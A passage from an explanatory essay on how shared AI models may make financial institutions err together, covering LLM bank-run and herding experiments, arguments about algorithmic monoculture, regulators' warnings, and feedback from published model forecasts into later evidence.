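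The 77% is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues chose the bank's cash and assets so that it could either survive or fail, and they did not run the game with people. They also asked each depositor for a probability of withdrawing, then used that probability to draw the decision at random. A depositor who gave 5% in every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in the twelve rounds, which may account for some of the failures. One model played all the depositors in each run, so the experiment can't show whether using models from different suppliers would have helped.

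When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. The coalition worked partly by locking up money and partly by giving the remaining depositors a reason to expect others to stay, so it changed a self-fulfilling forecast as well as the actions that followed from it. Some models gained nothing from this change, and with one of the GPT models the bank failed in every run, with or without a coalition. Across the games, runs in which participants had committed over 45% of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they had committed no more than 10%.

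### Following the crowd

Researchers at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reached a more comforting result. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals, this time with four language models, two from Anthropic, one from Meta and one from Amazon. Traders could buy, sell or do nothing with an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Before choosing, each trader received a private hint that was right 70% of the time and saw what earlier traders had done. Herding here means ignoring one's own hint to do what most earlier traders did.

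The professionals herded in about 5% of their decisions and the models never did. The models bought after a good hint and sold after a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a second version, the asset might also keep its starting value of 50, in which case some of the earlier trades meant nothing. The models followed their hints 97% of the time in this version, compared with 51% for the professionals.

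The models kept to their own hints partly by mistake. Earlier trades contain information about other people's hints, and in the second version following those trades was sometimes more profitable. At one point, when the price was 62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one. The correct values, given the earlier purchases, were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. When Hansen and Lee told the models how to make the most profitable decision, the models herded in 47% of decisions and their average payoff was about four times as high. An investment firm would have good reason to give its model the same instructions.

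The experiment also gave each trader an independent hint that was right 70% of the time, so about 22 of the 32 traders would be right and ten wrong. If the hint were itself a forecast from one shared model, all 32 would be wrong together 30% of the time, and following it more closely would make their trades more alike. In the first version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2025) left the effects of shared models to other researchers. Their finding is good news for institutions with private information, but it is little evidence about those that rely on a common source.

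One variation of the experiment, in which Hansen and Lee labelled the hints with colours, did uncover a shared habit. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed the hint 99% of the time. Reversing the colours cut this to 51%, and the models traded against the hint in 25% of decisions. The instructions explained what each colour meant, so the usual associations of red and green must have interfered.

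Other experiments disagree about how varied model traders are. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models usually kept prices near an asset's true value, with fewer booms and crashes than human traders produce, and finished with more similar amounts of money. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which put six traders in a market for fifty periods, found that different models behave very differently. It suggests that earlier markets may have looked calm because researchers had tested too narrow a range of models. Fu and colleagues' depositors did not behave calmly, but both the models and the task were different. Depositors have more reason to follow the crowd, because the bank may run out of money before they withdraw, while a trader can hold an asset until its true value emerges.

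### The case for one shared algorithm

Some scholars think the danger of sharing an algorithm is exaggerated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines the objections to using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain kind, mostly in hiring. Critics fear that an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by every firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however the firms rank them. A firm that can't hire its top candidate hires the next, so a shared ranking changes who is left without a job but not how many people are.

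This defence doesn't carry over to forecasting, because nothing limits how many institutions can hold the same forecast. When one town decides not to prepare for a flood, the next town doesn't have to choose differently. Hedden and Raghavan contrast hiring, which does have such a limit, with film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They accept that a single ranking would exclude more people in the case of awards. Markets also have a limit, since every seller needs a buyer, but it makes agreement more harmful because institutions that all want to sell can't move on to a second choice as employers can.

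Their second argument is about accuracy. Many independent algorithms contain more information than one, but a shared algorithm can combine them all. Hedden and Raghavan simulated the hiring of 1,000 candidates whose quality the firms could only estimate. Firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates hired the best people, firms that each used their own estimate did nearly as well, and firms that all relied on a single estimate did worst. They add that competition limits the damage, because a firm will profit from finding good candidates that the shared algorithm overlooks.

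A combined forecast would also be more accurate, but that may not make up for failing together. In the ten-town example, separate forecasts left an average of 0.12 towns per flood without pumps. To match that, a shared forecast could miss only 1.2% of floods, while each separate forecast missed 30%. The comparison depends on how much the towns can help one another. If they couldn't share pumps at all, only the average number of unprepared towns would matter, and any improvement in accuracy would make the shared forecast better. Hedden and Raghavan's case is therefore strongest where each institution bears its own loss and neither helps nor hurts the others.

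Competition also varies in how much it rewards someone for being right when others are wrong. An investor who sees that everyone else is too pessimistic about a sound company can profit by buying its shares, if they have enough money to wait. But a depositor who correctly believes that a bank is sound gains little by staying if the others leave.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a shared algorithm learns less. When people repeatedly choose between two options, always take the one with the better record so far, and all share one record, an unlucky start can put everyone off the better option for good. If several groups keep separate records, at least one group will probably keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely than separate records to leave society mistaken about which option is better.

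Forecasters' shared errors are harder to correct when decisions based on the forecasts hide the outcome. Everyone learns who won an election, whatever they had forecast, but a bank that rejects a loan applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. If every bank's model is too pessimistic about some kind of small business, no bank lends to such businesses and no evidence appears to correct the forecast. Hedden and Raghavan expect lending to resemble hiring, since lenders have a certain amount of money to lend and must go further down their list of applicants to lend it all. But a lender that expects too many defaults can buy government bonds instead.

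### The authorities' warnings

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 large economies, has warned about shared AI models for several years. Investment Executive reported that the Board's 2024 study listed more correlated markets and greater dependence on outside suppliers among the possible effects of AI, and complained of limited data on how firms use it. In October 2025 the Board said that too many institutions using the same models and specialised hardware could lead to herd-like behaviour, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes the Board's evidence as a survey of member authorities, interviews, public information and discussions with the industry. Such evidence can show that many firms depend on a few suppliers, but measuring how often the suppliers' models are wrong together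 would require the models' forecasts.

The Financial Stability Board's more recent work deals with other matters. In a June 2026 consultation, it proposed twelve sound practices for financial institutions, covering governance and the stages of developing and using AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026). A bank could follow all of them and still make the same errors as its competitors. In August, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned of a disorderly fall in markets and of the risks of the most advanced AI. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the letter's AI warning as one about cyber risk.

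Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 report by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee for the concern that a concentrated market for AI could make trading more correlated. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, as Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reported. Despite an apparent conflict, his warning is compatible with the Federal Reserve researchers' experiment if institutions act alike because they share a model rather than because they copy one another. The models' behaviour once they were instructed to maximise profit also gives some support to Barr's concern.

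Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their report for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system as a whole, but the views are their own. They rely on economic reasoning, earlier research and surveys of how banks, insurers and asset managers use AI, and they do not measure shared errors. They add a danger that the trading experiments leave out. People tend to abandon an algorithm quickly once they see it make a mistake, so the discovery of a fault could make many institutions reverse their positions at once. For example, a public announcement that a widely used model had underestimated a bond's risk might set off sales that the error had not caused.

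Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that regulators review how much capital and cash banks must hold, because AI could make runs faster. They also suggest examining the rules that halt trading when prices fall sharply. Both proposals resemble the measures that worked in the simulations, because they give institutions more time or more reserves and don't require anyone to know which forecast is wrong.

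### When forecasts come back as evidence

A slower kind of feedback begins when someone publishes a model's forecast. Other forecasters may find it in a search, traders may act on it, and companies may later train new models on it. Even if the outcome doesn't change, the evidence models use comes to include their own earlier forecasts.

Search can make a system count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an event usually has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and a system finds a report that doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. A website publishes this forecast. If a second system treats the forecast as new evidence and doubles the odds again, it arrives at 50%, and a third that does the same arrives at 67%, even though the first report is still the only evidence. Real systems don't multiply odds this crudely, but a published forecast can mislead them in the same way that repeated copies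 of one agency's report can.

Market prices can lose their value as a check in a similar way. Suppose many investors estimate probabilities using the mixture that did best in one of Bridgewater's tests, one-third model forecast and two-thirds market price. Their model's own forecast gives an event a 40% chance, while other traders correctly give it 20%. Suppose also that the price is the average of the two groups' estimates, weighted by their shares of trading.

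| Share of trading that follows the model | Market price | Forecast after using the price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% |
| 90% | 35% | 37% |

The price corrects most of the model's error when few traders use the model, but contains most of that error when nearly all of them do. As more traders use the model, the forecast and the price also move closer together, so a user who checks one against the other will grow more confident even as the check becomes less useful. Tests run while few traders used language models would overstate how much a price can help once many do.

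Training text is the slowest route. If many websites repeat a forecast this year, a model trained on those pages next year may treat it as common opinion. After an election, reports of the result will soon outnumber the old forecasts. But a question such as whether a country will default within twenty years may stay unresolved for years, and in the meantime each generation of models may learn from what the previous one wrote.

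The sources give little direct evidence on how strong these effects are. The closest case among them is Ross and colleagues' hypothetical about medical billing, in which hospitals use models to write claims that bring in more money, and insurers train their own models on those claims to decide which to refuse. Each side's output becomes the other's input, and a habit that many hospitals' models share can lead many insurers' models to refuse the same claims, including some that are justified.

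Forecasting systems could avoid some of this by recording where each probability came from and leaving out those that other models produced. This would be easy with a public archive of labelled forecasts, but much harder with a news article that quotes "analysts" without mentioning that they had asked a language model.
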